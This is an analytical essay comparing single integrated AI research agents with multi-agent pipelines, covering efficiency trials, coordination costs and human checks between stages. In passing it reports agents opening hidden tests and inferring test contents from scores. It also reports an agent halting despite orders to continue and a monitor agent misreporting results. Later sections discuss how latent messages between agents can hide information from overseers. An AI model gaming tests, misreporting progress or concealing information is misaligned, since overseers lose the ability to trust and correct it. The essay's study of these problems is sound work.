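The single agent improved the model moderately at first and then plateaued. The subagents pulled ahead early. With 300-second runs, they made seven improvements in 50 rounds, while the relay made three. The subagents also had the lowest rates of crashes and of programs that failed the check before training. The relay was more fragile because one expert's error could clash with the next expert's edit. Typical faults were missing imports and mismatched layer sizes.

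However, the three systems did not use equal computing over the fifty rounds. The single agent trained at most once per round. The subagents trained up to three times per round, plus a fourth time if at least two of them had beaten the current best. That can have happened in at most the seven rounds that produced an improvement, so the subagents had at most 157 training runs, or about 13 hours of training. The relay had at most 50 runs, or about four hours, plus any reruns after crashes.

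If nearly every proposal reached training, the subagents made one improvement per 22 runs and the relay made one per 17. The subagents had only seven successes and the relay three, so this difference could easily be luck, but it gives no reason to think the subagents used their computing better. The subagents also did more runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score. Every system kept a change after a single good run, and small differences between training runs are partly chance.

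The gap in failed programs is also puzzling. Shen and colleagues attribute the single agent's many failures to writing complex code without feedback. But each subagent does the same job on the same model, and the only extra feedback it gets is a longer list of earlier failures. The structure shouldn't much affect the quality of a program that one agent writes on its own, so some of the gap may be chance.

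The experiment doesn't show which system would finish first. Shen and colleagues didn't count the time agents spent writing and repairing programs toward the budget, and the relay's six edits have to happen in sequence. A laboratory with three cards, however, could shorten the subagents' rounds by training their versions at the same time, so each round would need at most ten minutes of training instead of twenty.

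The subagents' improvements were also narrow. Round after round, they kept cutting the width of certain layers, from four times the model's basic width to 0.75 times. The relay made fewer but broader changes. One of its improvements changed how far back the model's layers look in the text, the learning-rate schedule and the size of a lookup table, all at once. Such coupled decisions would belong in one block of a design structure matrix. Each expert could see the current program and the earlier experts' reasons, so the relay resembled one agent considering the same draft from three viewpoints. Shen and colleagues recommend subagents for broad, simple searches and specialists for deeper changes. They support the advice about specialists with a handful of examples of the relay's changes, and they concede that subagents were the better choice for the task they tested.

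### One agent with many machines

A laboratory can also run experiments in parallel by giving one agent many machines. SkyPilot, whose software runs jobs on cloud computers, did this with Karpathy's loop. Its agent had 16 GPUs and ran about 910 experiments. At five minutes each, these would take 76 hours on one GPU but could take under five hours on 16. This arrangement has no handoffs between researchers, but only one agent decides what to try next.

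Most of the longer trials use the nanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a GPT model with 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as efficiently as possible. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, considers such competitions useful evidence because they resemble real AI research and have a public record of human progress.

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how Codex and Claude Code spent two weeks on a version of the speedrun where only the optimiser and related settings may change. The score is the number of training steps needed to reach the target loss. The agents made about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 GPU-hours, an average of roughly 42 GPUs. Claude reached 2,930 steps and Codex 2,950, against a human baseline of 2,990.

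These were integrated agents because one lead agent coordinated each project, though both started subagents for research and other side jobs. The main weakness was that work stopped whenever the lead agent did. In the first session, Claude lost about 22 hours because it repeatedly decided that it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions, despite orders to continue. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours on small variations of the same settings. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to see what an agent was doing.

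The same project gives some evidence on handoffs. In the first session, each agent worked alone and then wrote down its best directions for the other. Codex had reached 3,296 steps before it received Claude's notes and reached 3,205 afterwards, still well behind Claude's 3,100. In a later session, both agents started with both agents' previous states, and they finished almost level, with Claude at 3,040 and Codex at 3,037. This fits the view that a short note transfers less than the full record of the work. But the agents also had new ideas, more time and better instructions in the later session, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the fuller record.

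Prime Intellect also used a separate Claude agent to report on progress. At one point this monitor gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps, although Codex had already reached 2,949, because it left out a result that Codex had not yet committed to the shared code. Nobody had told it to count only committed results. A person caught the error by checking the data. In an automated pipeline, the next agent might have started from the worse recipe.

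A single agent working on a whole project did not always connect related ideas. Codex tested two of the most useful optimiser changes about 74 hours apart, although they were nearly the same, with one rescaling the adjustments before a certain step and the other after it. Neither agent reliably checked for new outside contributions once it had started. Claude found another important method only because someone restarted it and it read the competition's latest submissions.

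Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) reports a larger trial, with 153 runs by 18 models. Each run had eight GPUs and no internet access, and the best runs continued for days. The agents started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the human record was 2,600. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 3,010 steps after one day and 2,726 after 8.7 days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record.

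Almost all the models found similar ideas, and the best ones differed mainly in how they treated earlier results. A negative result in this work applies only to the recipe the agent tested. Weaker models dropped an idea after one bad run, sometimes one caused by their own bug. Stronger ones kept weak signals, tested them again when the recipe had changed, and removed components that no longer helped. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt individually but helped together, and one late return to an old idea saved 31 steps.

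A pipeline could easily lose this kind of information. If an evaluation service returns only "no improvement", the proposing agent has no reason to try the change again two days later in a different recipe. But a detailed shared log might preserve the weak signals just as well, and the trial compared models rather than structures, so it doesn't show that a single agent is needed. The trial does suggest that such a log would have to include the recipe each change was tested in, the size of the effect and the number of runs behind it.

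Some of the agents divided their own work. One asked several subagents for proposals and later found unexpected changes in its code. It suspected that a subagent had edited the shared folder. In later requests, it told subagents to analyse the results and suggest experiments, but not to edit files or launch runs, which left it in sole control of the program.

### What the extra experiments buy

A lead agent with many machines can spend a lot of money quickly. METR measured what agents achieve with their budgets by comparing them with human contributors to the speedrun, this time on the main version, where the score is training time. It proposes a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would make the same improvement. On a smaller budget the agent would achieve more, and on a larger one the person would.

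To estimate the cost of the human work, METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model judge the effort behind each contribution. The combined estimate was about 16 hours of work per 1% reduction in training time, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

METR then had six models try to speed up training, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each had 32 GPUs and could spend up to $10,000, including computing, over five days. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster and GPT-5.5 about 1%, which gave expenditure horizons of $3,300 and $2,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated their final runs many times.

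The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if a person could gain 1% for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if the same gain cost $10,000. The starting recipe already contained some improvements by AI, which leaves less for agents to find. METR's comparison covers only agents working alone, not people working with agents.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90% of most agents' spending. METR thinks a better setup would reduce this, since the agents had continuous access to all the machines and probably ran more experiments than they needed. The human contributors worked mostly on one GPU, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Parallel machines still helped a little. In earlier tests with a single machine of eight GPUs, agents spent more time waiting and used their model at about half the rate. METR's informal impression was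 that their experiments were also slightly less ambitious.

Running an agent twice doesn't double the gain, even if the agent beats a person with a budget of $1,000. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones. This limit bears directly on dividing research. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of the training program, largely combinations of a few settings. The competition's maintainer judged about 70% of the agents' ideas good enough to accept but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs".

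This explanation fits Shen and colleagues' subagents, which kept returning to the width of one kind of layer, and Prime Intellect's 18 models, which found similar ideas without contact with one another. Extra agents therefore add much less than the number of extra runs would suggest, unless something makes them search in different places. Assigning them specialties is one way to do this, and may be why the relay's changes were more varied.

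### A pipeline that writes papers

FARS is a full pipeline, with separate agents for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. Shen and colleagues report that it ran for 417 hours, produced 166 papers, and used 21.6 billion tokens at a total cost of $186,000. On average, it produced a paper every two and a half hours at a cost of about $1,120.

The interval between papers doesn't show how long each paper took. If the four agents were always working on four different papers, and every stage took equally long, a new paper would appear every two and a half hours even though each took ten. With several copies of each agent, each paper could take much longer at the same rate of output. The time per paper matters more than the output rate when each project builds on the last, and less when the projects are independent.

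Producing many separate papers is also the easiest kind of research to divide, because one paper need not wait for another. Dividing the work within each paper is harder, since an experiment agent works from a plan it did not write. The AI Scientist, which Shen and colleagues describe as a linear, single-agent pipeline, produced papers much more cheaply, but it is an earlier system that used different models and ran different experiments, so we can't tell how much of the difference in cost per paper comes from dividing the work.

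A count of papers is a weak measure of research, and Kong and colleagues' doubts about the quality of end-to-end systems also apply to FARS. Gains can disappear when runs are repeated, as they did for two of the six models in METR's trials. To compare FARS with an integrated agent, researchers would need to run both on the same questions and repeat the experiments behind a sample of the papers.

### Why proofs are easier to divide

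In September 2026, OpenAI used about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. This was many times more agents than any of the training experiments used. Such large numbers can be useful in mathematics partly because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

Suppose a theorem follows from two lemmas, or intermediate results. The orchestrator writes the exact statement of each lemma. One agent can then assume both and prove the theorem while other agents work on the lemmas. The agents need to share only these statements, not their reasoning, because the checker accepts a proof only if it establishes exactly the stated result. Each lemma can be confirmed separately, like each dial in Simon's safe that clicks when set correctly. Fifty agents can also try fifty approaches to the same lemma,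 and only one needs to produce an accepted proof.

Some of the work remains hard to divide. The orchestrator must choose lemmas that are true, provable and sufficient for the theorem. If one turns out to be false, the agents that relied on it may have wasted their effort. Choosing the lemmas is like guessing where to break a loop in a design structure matrix, and a good choice can depend on understanding the whole problem. A formal statement can also fail to express what the mathematicians meant, and the checker will not detect that.

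A lemma's most useful property is that it stays proved whatever else the agents change, and training results lack this property. A better optimiser setting may stop helping when the architecture changes, as the agents in Prime Intellect's trial kept finding. Training results are also noisy. Prime Intellect's closest equivalent to a proof checker was a program that the agents could not edit, which accepted a new record only if eight training runs met a strict average. This makes an undeserved record unlikely, but every check requires eight runs, and approval of one recipe doesn't show that any of its components will keep working in another agent's recipe.

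The success of 10,000 agents in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that a similar number could speed up the design of a new model. It is better evidence that they could speed up parts of AI research where results can be checked exactly, such as making a routine faster while keeping its output identical.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment has compared an integrated agent with a decomposed pipeline on the same research problem for weeks, using the same model and amount of computing. Kim and colleagues held the model and tools fixed, but their tasks took a lone agent only about seven turns. Shen and colleagues used a real research task, but with unequal numbers of training runs. Prime Intellect suggests that a team of agents could reduce costs by giving monitoring or coding to cheaper models, but it did not test such a team against one agent.

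Comparing the two structures takes repeated runs because results vary by chance. In Prime Intellect's August trial, two runs of the same model in the same setup were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Kimi K3 reached 2,930 steps in one software setup and 2,974 in another, but a 44-step gap between single runs could easily be due to chance.

If two runs typically differ by 54 steps, the standard deviation is about 48 steps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 50 steps between the two structures, researchers would need about 15 runs of each. At eight GPUs per run, running all 30 for two weeks would take about 80,000 GPU-hours, nearly six times what Prime Intellect used in May. This assumes that runs would still differ by about as much after two weeks, which might not be true because the effects of early luck could shrink or grow.

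A comparison with equal computing would also have to count the time when GPUs are idle. One agent may leave GPUs idle while it thinks, and a group may fill them with near-copies of the same experiment. If researchers count only the GPU-hours each system used, a slow agent looks efficient. To compare speed, they should give both systems the same machines for the same number of days and measure how soon each reaches a fixed target.

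## Whether more capable models shrink the costs

Most measurements of coordination overhead come from models that have since been surpassed, so a laboratory choosing a structure has to guess how that overhead will change. Better models strengthen the case for separate services in some ways and for integrated agents in others.

More capable models reduce the drawbacks of splitting research into separate services. They write more complete briefs and are more likely to notice when a result they receive makes no sense. Copies of one model also start with the same general knowledge, so a brief needs to cover only the project itself. If a summary would leave out too much, one copy can give another the whole record of its work, though the second copy must use tokens to read it.

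But better models can also handle larger tasks alone, which removes much of the reason to divide the work. An agent that can keep track of a two-week project doesn't need to hand half of it to another agent.

### The best number of parts

Suppose a project contains 80 hours of work. Agents lose track of long jobs, so assume that a job of *L* hours needs another *L*²/100 hours of repairs. A 20-hour job needs 4 extra hours, and the whole project, done as one job, needs 64. Each part also takes 4 hours to specify, hand over and check, even if there is only one part. If agents do the parts one after another, *k* parts take

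80 + 64/*k* + 4*k* hours.

The best number of parts is √(64/4) = 4, and the project then takes 112 hours. With one part or sixteen, it would take 148 hours.

The table compares this model with three better ones. In the parallel columns, all parts run at once and a coordinator deals with handoffs one at a time.

| Model | Repairs if undivided | Cost per part | Best number of parts in sequence | Time | Best number of parts in parallel | Time |
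|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present model | 64 h | 4 h | 4 | 112 h | 5 | 38.6 h |
| Handoffs improve more | 32 h | 0.5 h | 8 | 88 h | 13 | 12.8 h |
| Both improve equally | 16 h | 1 h | 4 | 88 h | 9 | 18.1 h |
| Long jobs improve more | 8 h | 2 h | 2 | 88 h | 6 | 25.6 h |

When the parts have to run in sequence, the best number of parts depends only on the ratio between the two costs. All three better models finish in 88 hours, but one does best with eight parts and another with two.

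When the parts can run at once, the best number of agents rises in all three cases, even for the model that mainly got better at long jobs. Easier handoffs let the laboratory use more agents at the same time, and a single agent can't match that however good it is at long jobs. Better models therefore favour integration most clearly in the serial parts of a project. The figures in the parallel columns are optimistic, though, because the calculation treats the 80 hours as perfectly divisible.

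### Folding a small team into one agent

*When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) gives direct evidence that one agent can replace a small team. Li turned each agent in three teams of three or four into a skill, a description of an ability with instructions for using it. A single agent then used all of a team's skills in one call to the model. The team for school mathematics, for example, had one agent to break a problem into steps, one to calculate and one to check. The single agent did all three tasks in labelled sections of one answer.

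The single agent scored 92% on the mathematics problems and the team 94%. On questions that required linking several facts, the single agent scored 88% and the team 84%. Across the three benchmarks, the single agent used 54% fewer tokens and took half as long, mainly because it read the material only once. Both systems scored 100% on the third benchmark, which involved writing programs, but Li counted any program with valid syntax as correct, so those scores don't measure quality.

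According to Li, this replacement can work without loss only if the agents all use the same model, all see the same history, and do work that can be put in order. A research pipeline meets these conditions if every stage runs on one model and receives the full record. Debates, independent attempts, and reviews in which the reviewer must not see the author's reasoning do not meet them. Li's teams had worked in sequence, so replacing them with one agent gave up no parallel work.

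The method becomes less reliable as the number of skills grows. Li built artificial libraries of 5 to 200 skills and tested whether models could pick the right skill for a task from the descriptions. Accuracy stayed above 90% up to about 20 skills, then fell to about 20% with 200. Similar skills caused most of the errors. With 20 clearly different skills, the models made no mistakes, but when Li replaced half of them with near-duplicates of the rest, accuracy dropped by 18 to 30%.

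Sorting the skills into groups, so that the model chose a group and then a skill within it, raised accuracy on large libraries from about 45% to about 84% for GPT-4o-mini and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. The agent still works in one context, but somebody has to divide its skills sensibly, much as Parnas had to divide his program.

These models date from 2024, and it's unclear how much the limit has changed since. GPT-4o was the stronger model, but its accuracy fell to half its maximum at about 84 skills, compared with 92 for GPT-4o-mini. However, GPT-4o was much better at telling similar skills apart. Li graded only the choice of skill, so the tests don't measure how often a wrong choice would have spoiled the final result.

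Newer models handle longer jobs. Data Science Dojo describes a test in which an Anthropic engineer had Claude models improve a training program by running repeated experiments, in sessions of up to eight hours. Claude Fable 5 improved it about six times as much as Opus 4.7 did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, lists long agentic tasks among the model's largest gains. Neither source shows whether a team of the same models would have done better or worse.

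### Harder tasks can reverse the result

Kim and colleagues' threshold implies that teams of agents stop helping once a lone agent succeeds 45% of the time. Better models should therefore stop benefiting from teams, but only if their tasks don't get harder too.

*It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a lone agent with a team, giving both the same model and computing budget. The lone agent scored 48.0% to the team's 40.5% on 200 questions about long documents, and 38% to the team's 33% on 200 questions about company filings. Gaps of this size could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the team helped.

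Guo and colleagues then used fixed rules to make the document questions harder, bundling several into one task or hiding the relevant document among irrelevant ones. On 150 of these harder tasks, the team scored 51.6% and the lone agent 12.3%. The lone agent had more to read than it could use in one context, while the team could assign different questions and documents to different agents.

They describe this as proof that such a reversal can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. The size of the gap is also hard to interpret, because the team did better on the harder tasks than on the originals, so the two sets must differ in some way besides difficulty. The rules also make the tasks harder in a way that suits a team, since several questions about several documents are nearly separate jobs. Working out why a training run failed can be just as hard without containing any separate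 jobs.

Their main experiment covered 12 datasets made harder in this way. A lone agent with tools scored 20.7% using a 4-billion-parameter model and 30.8% using a 9-billion-parameter one. Untrained teams scored 32.1% and 47.5%. Teamwork added about 11 points for the smaller model and about 17 for the larger, so its benefit showed no sign of shrinking between these two sizes. However, both models are tiny by the standards of late 2026.

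### Training agents to work together

Most agent teams use models trained to work alone. Training them together should make handoffs more efficient, because each agent can learn what the others need. Joint training is hard because the team gets one score for its final answer, which doesn't show which agent was at fault.

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming problems, using models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In a voting team, three agents answer and a fourth settles on one answer. In an orchestrated team, one agent plans, three work on solutions and a fifth writes the final answer. In a loop, an evaluator sends a generator's answers back until it accepts one or the attempts run out.

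Training improved every team. Zeng and colleagues also trained a model to solve the problems alone, then put copies of it in every role. These teams matched or beat the voting and orchestrated teams that had trained together. Only the loop gained more from joint training, and only when its generator and evaluator learned separately instead of sharing one set of adjustments. On mathematics with the middle-sized model, the loop's score rose from 28.7% to 57.6%, compared with 49.9% for a single answer from the model trained alone.

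The loop's advantage came largely from a limit on answer length. Its evaluator learned to send back answers that had been cut off, and its generator learned to finish them on the next attempt. Zeng and colleagues closed most of the gap for the two larger models without training a team, by letting the model trained alone write one longer answer.

Guo and colleagues found that training several roles together added 5.0 points to their smaller model's score, while training one role added 2.8. They didn't include a model trained alone, the comparison that made Zeng and colleagues' gains look smaller. Zeng and colleagues ran each training setup only once, on problems that needed no tools, so results on long agentic tasks could still differ.

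### Swarms and teams from the developers

The Chinese company Moonshot AI took a different approach with its Kimi models, training only the orchestrator and keeping the subagents fixed (*Agent Swarm Capabilities*). According to Zeng and colleagues, this avoids the problem of assigning credit and makes training more stable. A 2026 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, treats Kimi K2.5 as the main public example of a commercial orchestrator trained this way.

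Part of its training signal is the number of critical steps, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that had to happen in sequence. If an orchestrator takes 10 steps itself and launches 20 subagents at once, the slowest of which takes 12 steps, the count is 22, no matter how many other subagents ran. Starting another subagent improves the count only if it shortens that chain.

If those subagents took 120 steps in all, the swarm did 130 steps of work, with a longest sequential chain of 22 steps. Dividing 130 by 22 gives an ideal speedup of 5.9. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026), a paper on training a main agent and its subagents together, uses a similar ratio and cautions that it leaves out slow tools, communication and competition for machines. The real speedup is normally lower.

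Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, which uses up to 300 subagents and more than 4,000 tool calls per task, is 4.5 times as fast as a single agent working in sequence. Ten agents working perfectly in parallel could be faster. If runs with all 300 subagents reach the 4.5-fold speedup, Amdahl's law implies that about 22% of the work, including coordination, still happens in sequence.

The quality of the orchestrator matters more than the number of subagents. *SwarmBench* (2026) tested several models as orchestrators. Kimi K2.5 ran the largest share of its work in parallel, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time while running slightly less in parallel. *SwarmBench* attributes the difference to how well the orchestrator avoids repeated work and needless waiting, skills that should improve with better models.

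Anthropic's figures for web research suggest the same. R&D World (2026) reports that on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% with several agents, while the stronger Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and 93.3%. Using several agents cut errors by 27% for Opus 4.8 and 44% for Mythos 5, so the stronger model gained more, even though both scored far above the 45% threshold alone.

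According to Natural 20's *mythos 5 just got released*, the best score came from subagents that ran while the main agent kept working, and teams combined score and speed better than single agents. Agentpedia adds that teams saved the most time on problems that earlier Claude models had found hard. However, web searches are unusually easy to split, and a comparison of score and speed doesn't count the extra tokens. These results are a reason to expect splitting to have smaller drawbacks in literature searches and trials of settings, but a much weaker reason to expect this when deciding what a surprising loss curve means.

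### More copies or a larger model

A laboratory with a fixed amount of computing can run more copies of a model or train and run a larger one. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, discusses both as routes to systems more capable than large organisations of people. Running more copies doesn't make any one copy more intelligent, but millions of copies might together be far more capable. A larger model is better individually but needs more computing to run, which can leave less for long reasoning or for trying several approaches.

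Genewein and colleagues expect copies of one model to coordinate better than people do, because they can exchange information much faster. An AI chief executive could more or less talk to every employee, so it would need fewer layers of management. But it would still have to decide what to do with all the information.

They also estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a team of agents that uses three times as many tokens as a single agent costs what the single agent cost about ten months earlier. The extra tokens therefore matter less and less to a laboratory that is mainly short of time, but they still matter to one short of chips, because the chips running redundant agents could be running experiments.

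A model by the economist Johan Fourie, of how many people a research team employs, suggests that the effects on a project and on a whole laboratory can differ. In Fourie (2026), *AI and the Research Team*, AI does some of the tasks that junior researchers used to do, so each unit of work needs fewer people. It also makes each unit cheaper, so the laboratory takes on more work. The number of people can therefore rise at first and then fall, and it has at most one peak. The peak comes when AI does a share of the tasks equal to

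(*β* − *r*) / (*β*(1 − *r*)),

where *r* is the cost of AI relative to a person on the same task, and *β* measures how strongly output depends on carrying out the work, as opposed to the leader's judgement.

With *r* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.6, the number of junior researchers peaks when AI does 93% of the tasks. When AI does half the tasks, the laboratory does about 4.5 times as much work as it did originally and employs 2.2 times as many junior researchers. It employs 6.5 times as many at 93%, about 2.5 times as many at 99%, and none at 100%. Across the range of values that Fourie considers plausible, the median peak is at 91%.

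Fourie followed 2,279 lead researchers through 36,186 preprints up to December 2025 and found no detectable effect on team size from how exposed a researcher's work was to AI. Few researchers used coding agents regularly before late 2025, so this is a weak test of the model. If AI keeps improving at its recent rate, he expects the peak in early 2027 in fields whose work can be fully automated, or in 2028 once he allows for the time people take to adopt it.

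The same reasoning may apply to agents. With a better model, a project that used to need four agents might need only two, and the laboratory might respond by running ten projects instead of three. It would then use 20 agents instead of 12, even though each project had become more integrated.

### Copies make the same mistakes

Better models may not remove one weakness of large teams, which is that copies of a model tend to be wrong about the same things. Suppose several copies estimate how much a proposed change will help, and a laboratory averages their estimates. If the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then *n* copies reduce the error only as much as

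*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges would. With a correlation of 0.3, ten copies are worth 2.7 independent judges, a hundred are worth 3.3, and ten thousand are still worth only 3.3.

The voting teams that Zeng and colleagues trained had this problem. In 21 cases with the middle-sized model, two of the three agents agreed on a wrong answer and the third was right. The agent that chose the final answer picked the correct one only 4 times. It had learned to follow the majority, which is sensible when agents make independent mistakes but fails when they make the same one.

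Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* claims that the swarm "avoids groupthink structurally". Agents that work separately can't talk each other into an error, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debating agents did. But copies of a model still share the same training, so if the model has learned that a method never works, a hundred copies will probably all decline to try it.

A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but its copies still share those that remain. In AI research, training runs are a good way to correct these mistakes because their results don't depend on what the agents believed beforehand, but they can only correct beliefs that some agent chose to test. Using different models for different agents may also help, and is a reason to divide the work even if one agent could handle the whole project. Prime Intellect's August trial showed that using different models doesn't guarantee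 variety.

Genewein and colleagues attribute much of the gain from today's AI teams to parallel work, because the specialists in them are often the same general model with different instructions. They leave open whether copies of one model can achieve more by cooperating than by working in parallel. A laboratory could partly test this by having ten copies of one model and ten different models judge past proposals whose results are known, then counting how often the members of each group are wrong about the same proposals.

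## What human checks between stages cost in speed

Copies of a model share blind spots, so a person who reads the work between stages can catch mistakes that every copy would miss. An integrated agent can also stop and ask for approval, but each handoff in a pipeline already produces finished work for a person to check, and the next stage can't start without that work. A laboratory may therefore want to divide a project even when one agent would finish it sooner.

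### What a boundary allows

Drexler lists controls that developers can apply between components, and most of them carry over to the pipeline of four agents. Besides having a person read the proposal, the laboratory can test the coding agent separately on old plans for which the laboratory already has correct programs. It can give the test questions only to the evaluating agent. If something looks wrong, it can withhold the plan, which stops the project at that point.

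Hanson observes in *How Lumpy AI Services?* that Drexler's critics seem to agree with him that interfaces between services are easier to see and control than the services' insides.

Of these controls, withholding information slows research the least, because nobody has to wait for it. Destefanis and Aste's agents opened hidden tests. If only a separate evaluation service had had access to those tests, the agents could only have submitted programs and received scores. Drexler argues that a component cannot pass on information it doesn't have, however it encodes its messages, but he acknowledges that a system can infer some of what developers withhold. For instance, an agent that submits a thousand programs can learn a good deal about a test from the scores alone.

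Dividing the work can also make inspection harder. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that planning and discussion are spread across several agents' contexts, so no single log contains all the reasoning behind a decision, even if each log is readable. An integrated agent has one log, though after two weeks it may be far too long to read. In a pipeline, a reviewer can read a one-page proposal in minutes, but has to search several agents' logs to find out why the proposal left something out.

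### Messages that nobody can read

Drexler and Shah discussed by email what would happen to these controls if services communicated in forms they had learned. Drexler thought services could exchange opaque lists of numbers, and that developers could jointly train systems that often work together. Shah replied that the more developers integrate the services, the harder it becomes to tell what information a particular service lacks or to notice malicious behaviour.

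Agents can now communicate without writing text, at least in experiments with small models. A language model stores lists of numbers for every token it has read and uses them to produce the next one. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), each agent adds to this store without writing any words, then passes the whole store to the next agent. Only the last agent writes text. These teams ran 4 to 4.3 times as fast as teams that communicated in text, and produced 71 to 84% fewer tokens. On a set of easy science questions, a single model with 4 billion parameters used 724 tokens, a team that communicated in text used 2,420, and a team that passed on its stored numbers used 581 and was the most accurate of the three. *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) reports that compressing such messages sped up the models by up to 24 times.

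These figures overstate how much readable handoffs would slow a research pipeline. Part of the saving Zou and colleagues reported came from agents reasoning without words, not from changing the handoffs. The tasks were also short questions with no experiments to run. In the earlier example of a 120-minute research cycle, handoffs took 20 minutes. Making them four times as fast would save 15 minutes, an eighth of the cycle. If the cycle included a 24-hour training run, the same 15 minutes would be about 1% of it.

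When agents stop exchanging readable messages, people lose the most familiar way to check their work. In *Beyond tokens*, a survey of these methods, Liu (2026) points out that messages in ordinary language also serve as an audit log and help people find faults. Liu recommends text wherever people need to oversee the work, and learned messages for intermediate steps between closely linked agents when speed matters.

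Even if people can't read the messages between services, the laboratory can still stop the project, though they have less information for deciding when to do so. The laboratory can also still withhold information from a service, provided developers train the services separately. Joint training makes this less reliable, because corrections based on the evaluator's scores can pass information about the test questions to the coding agent. This supports Shah's objection, although the problem comes from the joint training, and a laboratory could use learned messages without it.

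Drexler suggests two ways to monitor components whose messages are opaque. Developers can train another network to extract a particular kind of information from a message. If it succeeds, the information is there, and if it fails, the information is probably absent, unless the sender is trying to hide it. Developers can also watch which services a system calls. For example, a system that organises food production would normally call services for cooking and delivery, so a request for help making neurotoxins should raise an alarm even if developers can't read the messages.

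An experimenter can also test messages without understanding them, by swapping one for another. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the message one agent sent another with a message about a different problem of the same kind. On competition mathematics, the original messages raised a small model's accuracy by 15 points compared with no message. Messages about the wrong problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so less than half of the gain came from what the first agent had worked out about the actual problem. With a larger model, the original messages raised accuracy by 10 points and wrong-problem messages raised it by 8.1. These tests used only 60 and 40 problems, so the exact split is uncertain. The method shows whether a message's contents matter, but it would do little to help a reviewer judge whether a proposed experiment is sensible.

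### Oversight from outside the loop

Drexler argues that human oversight need not slow basic AI research. He distinguishes three kinds of involvement. Participation, which he considers optional, means acting inside the research loop, where the next step may have to wait for a person. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results, for instance by trying new components in applications and using the outcome to decide where to spend resources. Monitoring means watching where information and resources go, and what the finished components can do, so that people can intervene. In his view, guidance and monitoring need not delay research because they happen outside the loop.

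He applies this only to basic research, which produces algorithms, training methods and tools. These need not affect the outside world until somebody builds an application with them. Applications often need extensive human involvement, which he treats as part of the job because their purpose is to give people what they want.

Drexler's argument is sound for the oversight it covers, but it leaves out the checks between stages that make a pipeline attractive. By his definition, a person who has to approve a proposal before the coding agent receives it is participating in the research, and so are the OpenAI researchers who judge which ideas to pursue. Drexler shows that a laboratory can keep some oversight at full speed if it gives up approvals between stages. He also assumes that research stays contained until somebody applies it, which is more plausible for a program that outputs a training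 recipe than for an agent with internet access.

### Hours or months

Peter McCluskey applied Drexler's proposals to curing cancer. Drexler wanted people to break such a goal into narrower ones, with a lot of help from AI, and to check that each was compatible with human welfare. *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes McCluskey's guess that the checks would delay a cure "maybe by hours, maybe by months" compared with a single agent. McCluskey expected most people to accept that delay for safety. He could not think of a realistic case where such a delay would create a strong incentive to use a single agent, but found this one "close enough to be unsettling".

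Both ends of McCluskey's range are plausible. Suppose the project has 500 subtasks and each needs a two-hour review. One person working eight hours a day would need 125 working days, or about six months. Ten people could finish in 12.5 days if the subtasks were independent. If there were enough reviewers and the longest chain of dependent subtasks were ten long, the reviews would add 20 hours. The delay depends much more on the length of that chain and the number of reviewers than on how long one review takes.

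The example shows why someone might want to remove the reviewers, though it doesn't contradict Drexler's claim about basic AI research, because cancer research is an application. Ngo makes this argument in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), saying that a company has no reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI suggests or on the way another carries it out. Narrow systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous.

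Drexler expects senior people to keep their authority because strategic decisions are rarely urgent. He argues that a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a person can choose among them quickly. Shah similarly compared the person to a driver who follows a navigation app but checks that the road is open. Ngo replied that this amounts to an AI acting on its own while a person stands ready to stop it.

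Whether a reviewer who only approves or rejects is worth the wait depends on how long the wait is compared with the rest of the cycle.

### One two-hour review per cycle

Suppose a person reviews each research cycle for two hours before the next one starts. The table shows the ratio of research time with these reviews to research time without them. In the last column, the reviewer works from nine to five on weekdays, and the agents wait at other times.

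| Length of a cycle | Reviewer always available | Reviewer in office hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| 1 day | 1.08 | 1.75 |
| 30 days | 1.003 | at most 1.09 |

With one-hour cycles, a reviewer working office hours gets through three cycles a day, or 15 a week, while unsupervised agents would complete 168. With one-day cycles, agents under review complete four a week instead of seven, mostly because Friday evening's result waits until Monday. The reviewer's limited hours cause far more of this delay than the review itself.

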